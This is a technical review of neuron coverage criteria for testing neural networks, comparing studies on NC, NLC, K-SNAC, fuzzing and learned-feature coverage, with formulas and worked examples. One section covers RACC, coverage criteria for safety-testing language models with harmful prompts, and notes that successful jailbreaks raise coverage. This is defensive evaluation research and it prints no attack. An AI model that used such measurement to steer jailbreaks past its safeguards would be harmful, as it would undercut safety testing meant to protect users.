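Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated how NC correlated with the attack success rate, which they treated as the rate of detecting defects, for each of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. They also calculated how NC correlated with two other qualities of a test suite, how natural its images looked and how evenly the network's answers were distributed. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

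| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with NC | Negative correlations with NC |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first row looks worse for coverage than it is, because only one of the 33 negative correlations was strong. Both strong positive correlations came from the same network under the same attack. The table below gives some of the individual correlations between NC and attack success, by threshold.

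| Network and attack | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet10 (digits), Carlini/Wagner | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| FCNet10 (digits), PGD | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| FCNet5 (digits), PGD | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.32 |
| ResNet56 (photographs), Carlini/Wagner | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet121 (photographs), Carlini/Wagner | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

For FCNet10, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 turned a moderate negative relationship into a strong positive one, and changing the attack removed it. ResNet56 showed a moderate positive relationship under both attacks at 0.2 and 0.5. Averaged over the networks, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.10. These results support the claim that NC has no consistent relationship with defect detection. They are weaker evidence that raising NC does harm, although the falling success rates suggest it does.

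The researchers scored naturalness with two measures from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the set contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, so a low distance means more natural images. The researchers left out the digits because both measures were designed for photographs. In 44 of the 64 results, higher coverage went with less natural images. Failures on unrealistic images are less useful to developers than failures on realistic ones.

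Evenness describes how the network's answers are spread over the classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues borrowed a measure from ecology, Pielou's evenness:

$$J = \frac{-\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in class $i$ and $S$ is the number of classes. For a digit classifier, $J$ is 0 if it answers "8" for every image, about 0.30 if its answers are split equally between two digits, and 1 if they are spread equally over all ten. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so the search for coverage pushed images toward those classes. The resulting suite may contain many failures, but most are of the same kind.

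Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making NC the objective of test generation, though they do not call it useless. They compare their result with earlier findings that code coverage is also a poor guide to how many defects a test suite finds. Their experiment supports the warning better than it supports a conclusion about coverage as a measure. Their attack has to satisfy the coverage term as well as fool the network, and almost any extra requirement would make it somewhat less successful. Measuring the coverage of an existing test suite imposes no such requirement.

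### Coverage-guided search and its rivals

Coverage-guided tools create failing inputs by trial and error. They alter an input, for example by blurring or rotating an image, keep the altered version if it raises coverage, and alter it again. A gradient-based attack such as PGD instead calculates how each pixel affects the network's error and changes the pixels to increase that error.

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided search with gradient-based test generation. Coverage-guided search was worse at finding failures, and its examples were less useful for making the network more robust through retraining. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with a larger network, higher-resolution images and more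 ways of generating tests. They confirmed that gradient-based generation finds more failures (p < 0.001) and found that examples that raised coverage were no better for retraining.

Unsurprisingly, a method that searches directly for failures finds more of them. Coverage guidance could still be worthwhile if it found different failures, and there is some evidence that it does. Yan and colleagues trained networks on gradient-based adversarial examples, but the training did not repair the failures that coverage-guided search had found. They thought this was because coverage-guided search can use alterations that have no gradient. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting the coverage-guided search to alterations that do have gradients, and adversarial training still did not repair the failures.

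This is the best result for coverage guidance in these two studies, but it doesn't show that the coverage score helped, because the random alterations might find the same failures without it. Testing this requires running the same alterations with and without coverage guidance.

Ren and colleagues ran such a comparison on language models. They generated 10,000 altered versions from 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided runs, a version that raised coverage went back into the queue for further alteration. They used the three criteria that take the least computation, NC, neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), first separately and then together.

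| Guidance | Adversarial examples among 10,000 generated texts | Gain over random alteration, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 1,589 | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 0.15 |
| NBC | 1,815 | 2.26 |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 2.12 |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 |

Ren and colleagues give the gain from all three criteria as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. The abstract's figure is correct, since the counts were 2,045 with the criteria and 1,589 with the random baseline, a difference of 456 out of 10,000. The gain is 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more adversarial examples than the random baseline.

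NC alone contributed 15 extra examples. If the generated texts were independent, the difference between two such runs would typically vary by about 50 by chance, so the gain from NC is indistinguishable from zero. The gains from the boundary criteria are too large for chance to explain.

However, some of the gain may come from putting altered texts back into the queue, whatever rule selects them. The baseline altered the original texts at random, whereas the guided search could alter the same text several times. Each additional change takes a text further from the original and makes a wrong answer more likely. A baseline that put back the same number of randomly chosen altered texts would separate this effect from that of the selection rule.

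Guidance also takes time. The three criteria together took about 265 seconds in the classification tasks and about 7,700 seconds in tasks where the model writes text. In the writing tasks, the researchers measured damage by the drop in BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference. Random alteration lowered BLEU by 7.11%, compared with 7.56% for guidance by NC and 10.65% for guidance by all three criteria.

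In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) studied another choice the tester has to make, namely which inputs to alter. They combined seven criteria with three rules for selecting starting inputs and ran every combination on four image datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. The criteria were NC, k-multisection coverage (KMNC), NBC, three forms of surprise coverage, and LSCD, which measures how far test inputs lie from the center of their class in the network's last layer. Each run altered images with effects such as fog, rain and motion blur for 15,000 rounds.

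They then retrained the networks on the failing images from one criterion and tested them on failing images from the other criteria. Average accuracy on these images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, and the choice of criterion made little difference. The rule for selecting which image to alter next mattered much more. TensorFuzz, an early tool, chooses mostly among the most recently altered images, so it mostly alters descendants of a few originals. DeepHunter becomes less likely to pick an image each time it alters that image. The researchers' own rule, Equalized Sampling, allows at most 100 alterations for each original image.

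| Selection rule | Share of starting images that led to a failure (average of four datasets) | Gain in accuracy on unseen failing images, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | 7.0% | 24.0 points |
| DeepHunter | 64.6% | 77.4 points |
| Equalized Sampling | 77.6% | 84.1 points |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, retraining with the TensorFuzz rule lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary test images by 42.8 points, whereas retraining with Equalized Sampling raised it by 3.4 points. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that coverage works only with a good choice of starting inputs. Because all 84 configurations used some coverage criterion, the experiment can't show whether coverage guidance is better than none.

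On each of the four datasets, guiding the search with NC produced the lowest or second-lowest final NC of the seven criteria. On CIFAR-100, the images from the NC-guided run reached 63.1% NC, while those from the LSCD-guided run reached 66.2%. This is likely because NC saturates early and then no longer helps the search choose which images to keep. Runs guided by KMNC took more than two days on average, while runs guided by LSCD took about two hours. If the results are this similar, a tester has little reason to use the slower criterion.

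### Coverage and robustness across networks

Other studies compare coverage with the quality of the network instead of the number of failures found. The largest early one is by Dong and colleagues, who trained 25 image classifiers from four families of networks, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network in three ways (FGSM, JSMA and Carlini/Wagner) and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples, which brought the total to 100 networks. They then measured eight coverage criteria for each network (NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, two top-k scores and two surprise scores).

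They used two robustness measures. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an input that can alter the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a higher value means a less robust network.

They compared coverage and robustness with Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Take every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher coverage also has the higher robustness score, and it disagrees if the order is reversed. With $A$ agreeing pairs, $B$ disagreeing pairs, $n$ networks and no ties,

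$$\tau = \frac{A - B}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose four networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by coverage and 2, 1, 4, 3 by robustness. The two rankings agree on the order of four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so Kendall's $\tau$ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean there is little or no relationship.

On both datasets, Dong and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between NC and CLEVER scores, from −0.16 to −0.29. NC had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one between SNAC and CLEVER on CIFAR-10. The coverage criteria correlated with each other, except the boundary criteria, which formed a separate group.

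In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether larger gains in coverage from adding adversarial examples to the test set predicted larger gains in robustness after retraining. They found no significant relationship for any criterion except top-k coverage, which correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness score on CIFAR-10.

The correlations also varied between families of networks. In the GoogLeNet family, which has wide layers, they were often the opposite of those in the other families, so a tester could not apply a rule learned on one design to another.

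### A variant with stronger correlations

Woo, Shin and colleagues, in *K-SNAC* (2025), blame some of these weak results on the way SNAC sets its limits. SNAC's limit for each neuron is its maximum activation on the training data, which can come from a single unusual image. If the training and test inputs come from the same source, the chance that at least one test input exceeds the maximum is about

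$$\frac{|D_{test}|}{|D_{train}| + |D_{test}|}$$

because the highest value is equally likely to belong to any input in the combined set. With 60,000 training images, a test set of 1,000 images gives each neuron a chance of 1.6%, and a test set of 10,000 gives it 14%. The score on ordinary data therefore follows the size of the test set. Woo and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

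K-SNAC replaces the maximum with a limit based on the neuron's mean $\mu_n$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n$ over the training data:

$$limit_n = \mu_n + k\,\sigma_n$$

If a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie below this limit when $k$ is 1.645, and 99% when $k$ is 2.326. Woo and colleagues tested both values on 36 networks and on test sets of different sizes. The correlation with test set size dropped to 0.14 and 0.20. The correlations with CLEVER lay between −0.58 and −0.75, while SNAC's were close to zero.

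Woo and colleagues misread the negative sign as meaning that higher coverage goes with greater robustness. A higher CLEVER score means a more robust network, so the sign means that higher coverage goes with less robustness, as Dong and colleagues conclude. The other results also point to less robustness, since K-SNAC rises with the Lipschitz constant (0.58 and 0.54) and with loss sensitivity (0.57 and 0.53), which measures how strongly a network's error responds to its input.

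The score may also carry little information about the test suite. By design, about 5% of ordinary inputs should exceed the lower limit for any given neuron. The chance that none of 1,000 such inputs exceeds it is $0.95^{1000}$, or practically zero. Even at the higher limit, the chance is only about 0.004%. If activations were normally distributed, K-SNAC would be almost saturated on the smallest test set in the study, which alone would explain why it hardly depends on size. Any remaining differences would come from neurons whose activations are not normally distributed, which is a property of the network.

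The study's sample is also smaller than it appears, because its 600 data points come from testing only 36 networks at many test set sizes. The Lipschitz constant depends only on a network's weights, so each network has the same value at every size. The adversarially trained networks were tested on a mix of clean and adversarial images and the others only on clean ones, so the different test sets may explain some of the correlation. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that K-SNAC helps find faults. They propose using coverage to see which parts of a network's activity a test set leaves unexplored, and they advise against treating it as a target to maximize.

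### Comparing networks or comparing test suites

Dong and colleagues and Woo and colleagues measured correlations across networks, which show whether networks on which a given kind of test set reaches high coverage tend to be robust. Judging a test suite requires a correlation across suites, which would show whether suites with higher coverage find more faults in the same network.

The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. In this invented example, a tester runs the same two suites on two networks:

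| | Suite 1: coverage | Suite 1: faults found | Suite 2: coverage | Suite 2: faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 40% | 8 | 50% | 12 |
| Network Q | 70% | 2 | 80% | 5 |

On each network, the suite with the higher coverage finds more faults, so coverage is a good guide for choosing a suite. But when a tester compares the networks using only one suite, higher coverage is associated with fewer faults. The weak correlations that Dong and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a criterion that ranks test suites well. A criterion could also predict robustness perfectly across networks and still give every test suite the same score.

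Dong and colleagues' results do undermine a different claim, that a network is safer if tests reach high coverage on it. They describe this claim as the assumption behind the coverage criteria, and on their evidence nobody should rely on it.

Harel-Canada and colleagues compared suites of equal size on the same network, which is the right comparison for judging test quality. But all their suites came from adversarial attacks, most of which were designed to raise coverage. Their evidence is therefore mainly about suites optimized for coverage, which may differ from suites that happen to have high coverage.

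A separate group, also led by an author named Yan, studied coverage in terms of test effectiveness and, unlike the earlier studies, reported some positive conclusions (Yan et al., 2020). They found that structural criteria, which count neurons or groups of neurons, and non-structural ones such as surprise coverage complement each other. This suggests that a tester could learn more from using both kinds than from either alone.

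### What would settle the dispute

An experiment to test whether neuron coverage measures test quality should hold the network fixed and vary only the test suite. A researcher would draw many suites of the same size from a large pool of realistic, labeled inputs without looking at coverage, then measure each suite's coverage and the faults it exposes. The suites should be the same size because larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults. The researcher should also balance the classes, since some classes activate more neurons than others.

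The pool of test images that suites are drawn from has to contain enough that the network gets wrong. Vekariya and colleagues used a digit reader that classified 98.98% of its 10,000 test images correctly, which leaves about 100 mistakes. A random suite of 1,000 images would contain about 10 of them, and most of the variation in that number between suites would be due to chance. The CIFAR-100 network they used was right on 74% of its test images, which leaves 2,600 mistakes.

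The hardest part is counting faults instead of failing inputs, since many altered copies of one image may share a single fault. Ordinary software has established categories of bugs, but networks have none, and Vekariya and colleagues list classifying faults as future work. One substitute is mutation testing, in which a researcher plants an artificial fault in each of many copies of a network and counts how many of the faulty copies a test suite exposes. This count gives a known standard for judging coverage, although running every suite on many copies takes a lot of computation. Its value also depends on how closely the planted faults resemble those that training produces.

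Neuron coverage would be a valid measure of test quality if, among test suites of equal size, those with higher coverage exposed more faults, and if coverage predicted this better than a simpler measure such as input diversity. This would have to hold across several architectures, and across several random initializations of each, because coverage may vary between training runs.

A separate experiment should test coverage guidance, using the same starting inputs, alterations and computing time in every run. The first run would keep altered inputs that raise coverage, the second would keep an equal number at random, and the third would use a gradient-based attack. If the first run exposed no more faults than the second, the gains that Ren and colleagues measured would come from repeated alteration. Comparing the first and third runs would show whether guided search finds faults that attacks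 miss, as the results of Yan and Yang suggest.

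## The case for replacing neuron counts with better units

Some researchers accept much of the evidence against neuron coverage (NC) but still think coverage inside a network is worth measuring. They think the early criteria failed by treating a single neuron as equivalent to a line of code. Their alternatives score whole layers, give extra weight to the neurons that matter most for the answer, or count concepts instead of neurons.

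The most detailed proposal is NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang presented in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*.

### Eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues plot the outputs of two neurons against each other, with one dot per input. Inputs of the same class form a cloud, and the clouds differ in shape and density between networks. If a cloud rotated by 90 degrees, the network would be behaving quite differently, but the score from a criterion that measures each neuron separately might hardly change. From such examples and some practical concerns, they derive eight requirements for coverage criteria.

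| A coverage criterion should | Reason |
|---|---|
| describe a neuron's continuous output precisely | a threshold reduces the output to on or off |
| capture correlations between neurons | the neurons of a layer process features jointly |
| analyze how a layer's outputs are distributed | different inputs produce different distributions, not different execution paths |
| take the density of that distribution into account | unusual behavior lies in thinly populated regions |
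| be able to use knowledge from the training data | training data reflect how the network works |
| allow calculation with matrices | this made older criteria over 100 times faster |
| update cheaply when a new input arrives | test generators add inputs gradually |
| need no settings chosen by hand | results depend heavily on such settings |

NLC meets all eight requirements, while none of the 12 earlier criteria checked does. This is weak support for NLC because the same people wrote the requirements and designed the criterion. But NLC is much faster than distance-based surprise coverage, taking 4.4 seconds instead of 432.5 seconds for 10,000 small photographs.

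### From variance to a layer score

NLC starts from the variance of each neuron's activation over the test suite:

$$\sigma_n^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(a_n - \mathbb{E}[a_n])^2\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all inputs. In the four-neuron example, with the values now taken as raw activations, neuron 1 outputs 0 and 1 on the two inputs, so its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. Neuron 3 outputs 0.6 both times, so its variance is 0. NC at a threshold of 0.5 counts neuron 3 as covered, but the neuron adds nothing to NLC because its output never changes.

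The next step is the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises:

$$\varsigma_{n_1,n_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a_{n_1} - \mathbb{E}[a_{n_1}])(a_{n_2} - \mathbb{E}[a_{n_2}])\big]$$

From input A to input B, neuron 1 rises from 0 to 1 while neuron 4 falls from 1 to 0.2. Their covariance is −0.2. A covariance matrix collects all these numbers for one layer, with the variances on the diagonal:

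$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & -0.075 & 0 & -0.2 \\ -0.075 & 0.0225 & 0 & 0.06 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 0.06 & 0 & 0.16 \end{bmatrix}$$

The score of a layer with $m$ neurons is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, divided by the number of entries. The score of the network is the sum over its layers $l$:

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} |\varsigma^{\,l}_{n_i,n_j}|$$

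In the example, the absolute values add up to 1.1025, and dividing by 16 gives 0.069. A higher value should mean a more diverse test suite.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each covariance, so −0.2 counts the same as 0.2. This weakens the quarter-turn example, because rotating the whole cloud of a two-neuron layer's outputs by 90 degrees swaps the two variances and flips the sign of the covariance, which leaves NLC unchanged.

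### Searching for failures with NLC

The best evidence for NLC comes from a search for failing images. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with operations such as brightness changes, rotation and blurring. A guided run kept each altered image that raised the criterion's score. The researchers tested ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the number of failing images each run kept.

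| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| NC | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The random run also put its altered images back into the queue, so repeated alteration alone can't explain NLC's advantage, although it might in Ren and colleagues' experiment on language models. But a guided run could try up to 50 alterations of an image before keeping one, whereas the random run kept the first. The table therefore compares the runs per image kept, not per unit of computing time.

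The NLC-guided images also scored as more natural on both measures that Harel-Canada and colleagues used. But the guided runs limited how much an image could change and the random run did not, which probably explains part of the difference.

### When a new test lowers the score

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is the main critique of NLC. Two of its five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped to design surprise coverage. Kim and colleagues consider the search experiment properly designed, but they dispute how Yuan and colleagues ranked noise copies and slightly attacked images in other experiments. Their more fundamental objection is that NLC lacks the basic properties of a coverage criterion.

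Suppose a test suite has two inputs, and a neuron's activations on them are +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If a tester adds two inputs with activations +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The variance score drops by more than a third, even though the tester removed no inputs and may have added two useful boundary cases.

Yuan and colleagues knew that adding an input can lower the variance, so NLC updates only when the value increases. Kim and colleagues show that this makes the result depend on the order of the tests.

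| Order of the inputs | Variance after the first two | Variance with all four | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | 100 | 62.5, so the last two don't count | 100 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | 25 | 62.5, so all four count | 62.5 |

To see whether this matters in practice, they computed NLC for the same test images in 20 random orders. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest scores as a share of the highest.

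| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

Fixing the order made the score the same every time, but the choice of order is still arbitrary. A gap of 10% would not have changed most of the rankings that Yuan and colleagues report, since the scores of their suites usually differed by a factor of two or more. But it could reverse the ranking of two similar suites, such as last month's and this month's versions of the same one.

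### No maximum and one dominant layer

NLC has no upper limit because a variance can be arbitrarily large. On the CIFAR-10 test images, NLC rose above its value on the training data by 1.03 for ResNet50 and by 403.95 for VGG16. Testers cannot tell from either increase how much testing remains, and they cannot compare the two.

The scale of the activations alone can change NLC. In a network with ReLU, a developer could double every output of one layer and halve the next layer's weights on those outputs. The network would give the same answer to every input, but the first layer's NLC would quadruple. Its k-multisection coverage (KMNC) would not change, because the sections would stretch with the activations.

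Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum for NLC. They argue that even 100% NC leaves most combinations of neuron values untested, and advise developers to raise NLC as high as they can. They also suggest that when a neuron's variance stays stable or tends to fall, testers have nearly exhausted its behavior. But variance also stabilizes when a tester keeps adding inputs of the same kind, so it could plateau after ten thousand daytime road scenes and no night scenes.

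Adding up the layers also lets one layer dominate the total. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer of ResNet50 supplied over 89% of its NLC on ImageNet, so a new test suite that doubled the score of every other layer would raise the total by at most 11%. They saw the same pattern in the other networks and on CIFAR-10.

The last layer of these classifiers outputs one number per class, and the class with the highest number is the answer. NLC therefore mostly measures how much these class scores vary, which a tester could calculate without looking inside the network. This may also explain part of NLC's success in the search, since images with unusual class scores are more likely to be misclassified. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, as code coverage reports do for files and functions. But one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower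 on others, which leaves no clear ranking.

### The determinant as a replacement

Kim and colleagues also object to summing the entries of the covariance matrix. They compare two layers of three neurons:

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the left-hand layer, neuron 2 varies with both neighbors. In the right-hand layer, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is unrelated to both. The absolute values add up to 16 in both layers, so NLC is the same. The sum also counts every covariance twice, because the entry for neurons 1 and 2 appears again as the entry for neurons 2 and 1.

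They propose the determinant of the matrix instead. It is the product of the eigenvalues, which are the variances along the principal axes of the cloud of activations, so it reflects the cloud's volume. The determinant is 56 on the left and 48 on the right.

Correlation between neurons raises the sum but lowers the determinant. Take two neurons that each have a variance of 1. If they vary independently, NLC is 0.5 and the determinant is 1. If they always rise and fall together, NLC is 1 and the determinant is 0. If coverage means the amount of space that the tests explore, the determinant is the better measure.

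Kim and colleagues concede that the determinant takes more computation and doesn't solve the other problems. It still has no maximum, and it can still fall when a tester adds inputs, since for a single neuron it is the variance. It is also zero whenever one neuron in the layer never changes, like neuron 3 in the four-neuron example, or when the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, however varied those inputs are.

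### What a coverage criterion must satisfy

The critique of NLC rests on three formal demands that apply to any criterion. The first is monotonicity, which means that adding tests never lowers coverage. For a criterion $f$ and test suites $X$ and $Y$,

$$X \subseteq Y \;\Rightarrow\; f(X) \le f(Y)$$

The score must also not depend on the order of the tests, and it must have a known maximum so that testers can set a goal and decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 100%, which is seldom practical for ordinary code either. A list of targets still shows a developer what remains untested.

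Criteria that count targets automatically satisfy the first two demands, because a neuron that one input has activated stays covered no matter what other inputs the tester adds or in what order. Like NLC, surprise has no natural maximum, so surprise coverage divides it into a fixed number of bands.

Kim and colleagues found no other criterion with the same shortcoming as NLC, but the cluster score of TensorFuzz appears to come close. TensorFuzz opens a new cluster when an input's activations are farther than a set distance from every existing cluster, so the score can depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose that distance is 1 and three inputs give activations of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. If the tester runs the 0.6 input first, the other two fall within its cluster and the score is 1. If the tester runs the 0 and 1.2 inputs first, the score is 2.

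A list of targets requires someone to draw boundaries between them. Two of the eight requirements, continuous measurement and no settings, rule out such boundaries. Kim and colleagues suggest that a measure of volume might avoid this conflict, because a region that contains all the activations so far can only grow. For a single neuron, such a region is the interval between the lowest and highest activations. Two inputs that produce activations of −10 and +10 would then cover everything between them, including untested values around ±5.

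A criterion can meet the formal requirements without being useful. For example, a score that gives one point per test input, up to 10,000, is monotonic, bounded and independent of the order of the inputs, but it contains no information about the network.

### Relations between neurons and the weight of each one

Causal coverage uses statistical independence tests to try to capture how neurons depend on each other. Two neurons in the same layer don't influence each other directly, but they may rise and fall together because both respond to a neuron in the layer before. An independence test can detect this by checking whether the link between them disappears among inputs on which the earlier neuron has about the same value. A covariance matrix of their layer shows only that the two move together.

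Other researchers keep a list of targets but weight them by importance. In *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, Alshareef (2023) reduced each chosen layer to a few hidden features with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Alshareef then cut each feature's range into intervals and built a Bayesian network, a set of probability tables that give the chance of a feature falling in each interval, given the intervals of the features in the previous layer.

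The weights come from disturbing one feature at a time. The more this changes the probabilities in the tables, the more weight the feature gets. Suppose three features have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A test suite that exercises only the first reaches 60% weighted coverage, and one that exercises only the other two reaches 40%. Without weights, the scores would be 33% and 67%.

Alshareef reports that the weighted scores reached higher coverage than the unweighted ones and that the search still found adversarial examples. Higher coverage under a new definition is not evidence of better testing. The second finding matters more, but it shows only that the weights did not stop the search from finding adversarial examples. Weighting features by their overall influence also risks directing tests toward those that usually affect the answer most, whereas a rare failure may depend on a feature that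 seldom matters.

### Counting safety concepts in language models

Wei and colleagues argue that most neurons in a language model are unrelated to safety and only add noise to a safety test. Their criteria, RACC, count concepts extracted from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one block to the next.

They first collect a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm. They record the model's hidden states for these prompts in layers 15 to 18 of 32 and apply PCA to find the 64 directions along which the prompts differ most. A new prompt $x$ gets a score on each direction $v_j$:

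$$f_j(x) = v_j^{T}\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for the prompt, $\mu_0$ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and the product measures how far $h(x)$ lies from $\mu_0$ along the direction. Six criteria turn these scores into coverage, and the final score is the average over the four layers.

| Criterion | What it counts | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | directions on which at least one prompt scores above a threshold | 5.0 |
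| Top-k feature coverage | directions that are among the strongest for at least one prompt | top 2 |
| Feature intensity coverage | sections of each direction's range that at least one prompt reaches | 10 sections |
| Semantic cluster coverage | clusters of calibration prompts that are the nearest cluster for at least one prompt | 32 clusters |
| Pairwise concept coverage | pairs of directions on which the same prompt scores above a threshold | 2.5 |
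| Cluster boundary coverage | clusters with a prompt that is nearest to them but still far away | distance 8.0 |

The pairwise criterion addresses the clown problem, in which a picture of a clown activates the nose neuron and the red neuron together. Suppose there are three directions and two prompts, with scores of (6, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 7). Directions 1 and 3 exceed 5.0, so safety feature coverage is two of three. The first prompt covers the pair of directions 1 and 2, and the second covers the pair 2 and 3. No prompt covers the pair 1 and 3, although the suite has exercised both directions separately. With 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs, few enough to count.

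All six criteria are monotonic, do not depend on the order of the tests, and never exceed 100%. Wei and colleagues also report that, on average, successful jailbreaks raise coverage more than other harmful prompts do, and that harmless prompts hardly raise it.

The directions may not be safety concepts. The calibration set contains only harmful prompts, so PCA finds how harmful prompts differ from one another. One direction might separate fraud from violence, and another long prompts from short ones. The procedure doesn't ensure that a direction corresponds to something a person could name. PCA also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. Wei and colleagues describe $f_j(x)$ as a magnitude, but their formula keeps the sign, so flipping a direction would change which prompts exceed the threshold.

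Coverage also depends on the calibration prompts. A kind of harm missing from them has no direction of its own, and 32 clusters made from 100 prompts average only about three prompts each.

Saturation is a problem here too. With the same thresholds for all models, a plain suite of harmful prompts reached a pairwise coverage of 45% on Vicuna and 48% on Llama-2, but 100% on Qwen-2.5, where no improvement to the suite could raise its score. Wei and colleagues offer a variant that sets the thresholds from the calibration data, which should help with the differences in scale between models.

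### Neurons or learned features

The choice of unit also depends on how networks store information. One influential idea is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French".

A single neuron can represent two features if they rarely occur together. Suppose its output is the strength of feature 1 minus the strength of feature 2. The output is positive when only feature 1 is present and negative when only feature 2 is present, so later layers can tell them apart. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel out. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. If a coverage metric counts a neuron as covered when its output is positive, a test containing only feature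 1 would cover this neuron, but a test containing only feature 2 would not.

Neurons can also mix features without superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose feature 1 raises two neurons equally, while feature 2 raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. A tester then needs different axes but no additional units. NLC depends on the choice of axes. If the two features have variances of 4 and 1 and each has its own neuron, NLC is 1.25. If the same features lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, NLC is 2, although the determinant of the covariance matrix is 4 in both cases.

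Under superposition, a tester needs more units than there are neurons. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes nonzero numbers. Each entry in the list is a learned feature, which researchers describe in words by looking at the texts that activate it.

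Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define coverage over such features. They call it Feature Activation Coverage:

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{\text{relevant features that the dataset activates}}{\text{relevant features that a large reference collection activates}}$$

A language model decides which features are relevant to the task. If the reference texts activate 200 relevant features and the dataset activates 150 of those, FAC is 75%, and the other 50 are listed as gaps, each with a description. This is closer to a report of untested lines of code than any neuron score is, because a person can read the list and write an input for each gap. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between FAC and a model's performance after training on the data. But they built FAC to choose training data, and the correlation doesn't show that a test suite with higher FAC finds more faults.

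Learned features have weaknesses too. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. An autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several entries, which would change the coverage percentage even if the tests stayed the same. The survey also lists instability between training runs as a known problem, so two testers who each trained an autoencoder on the same model could get different lists of targets.

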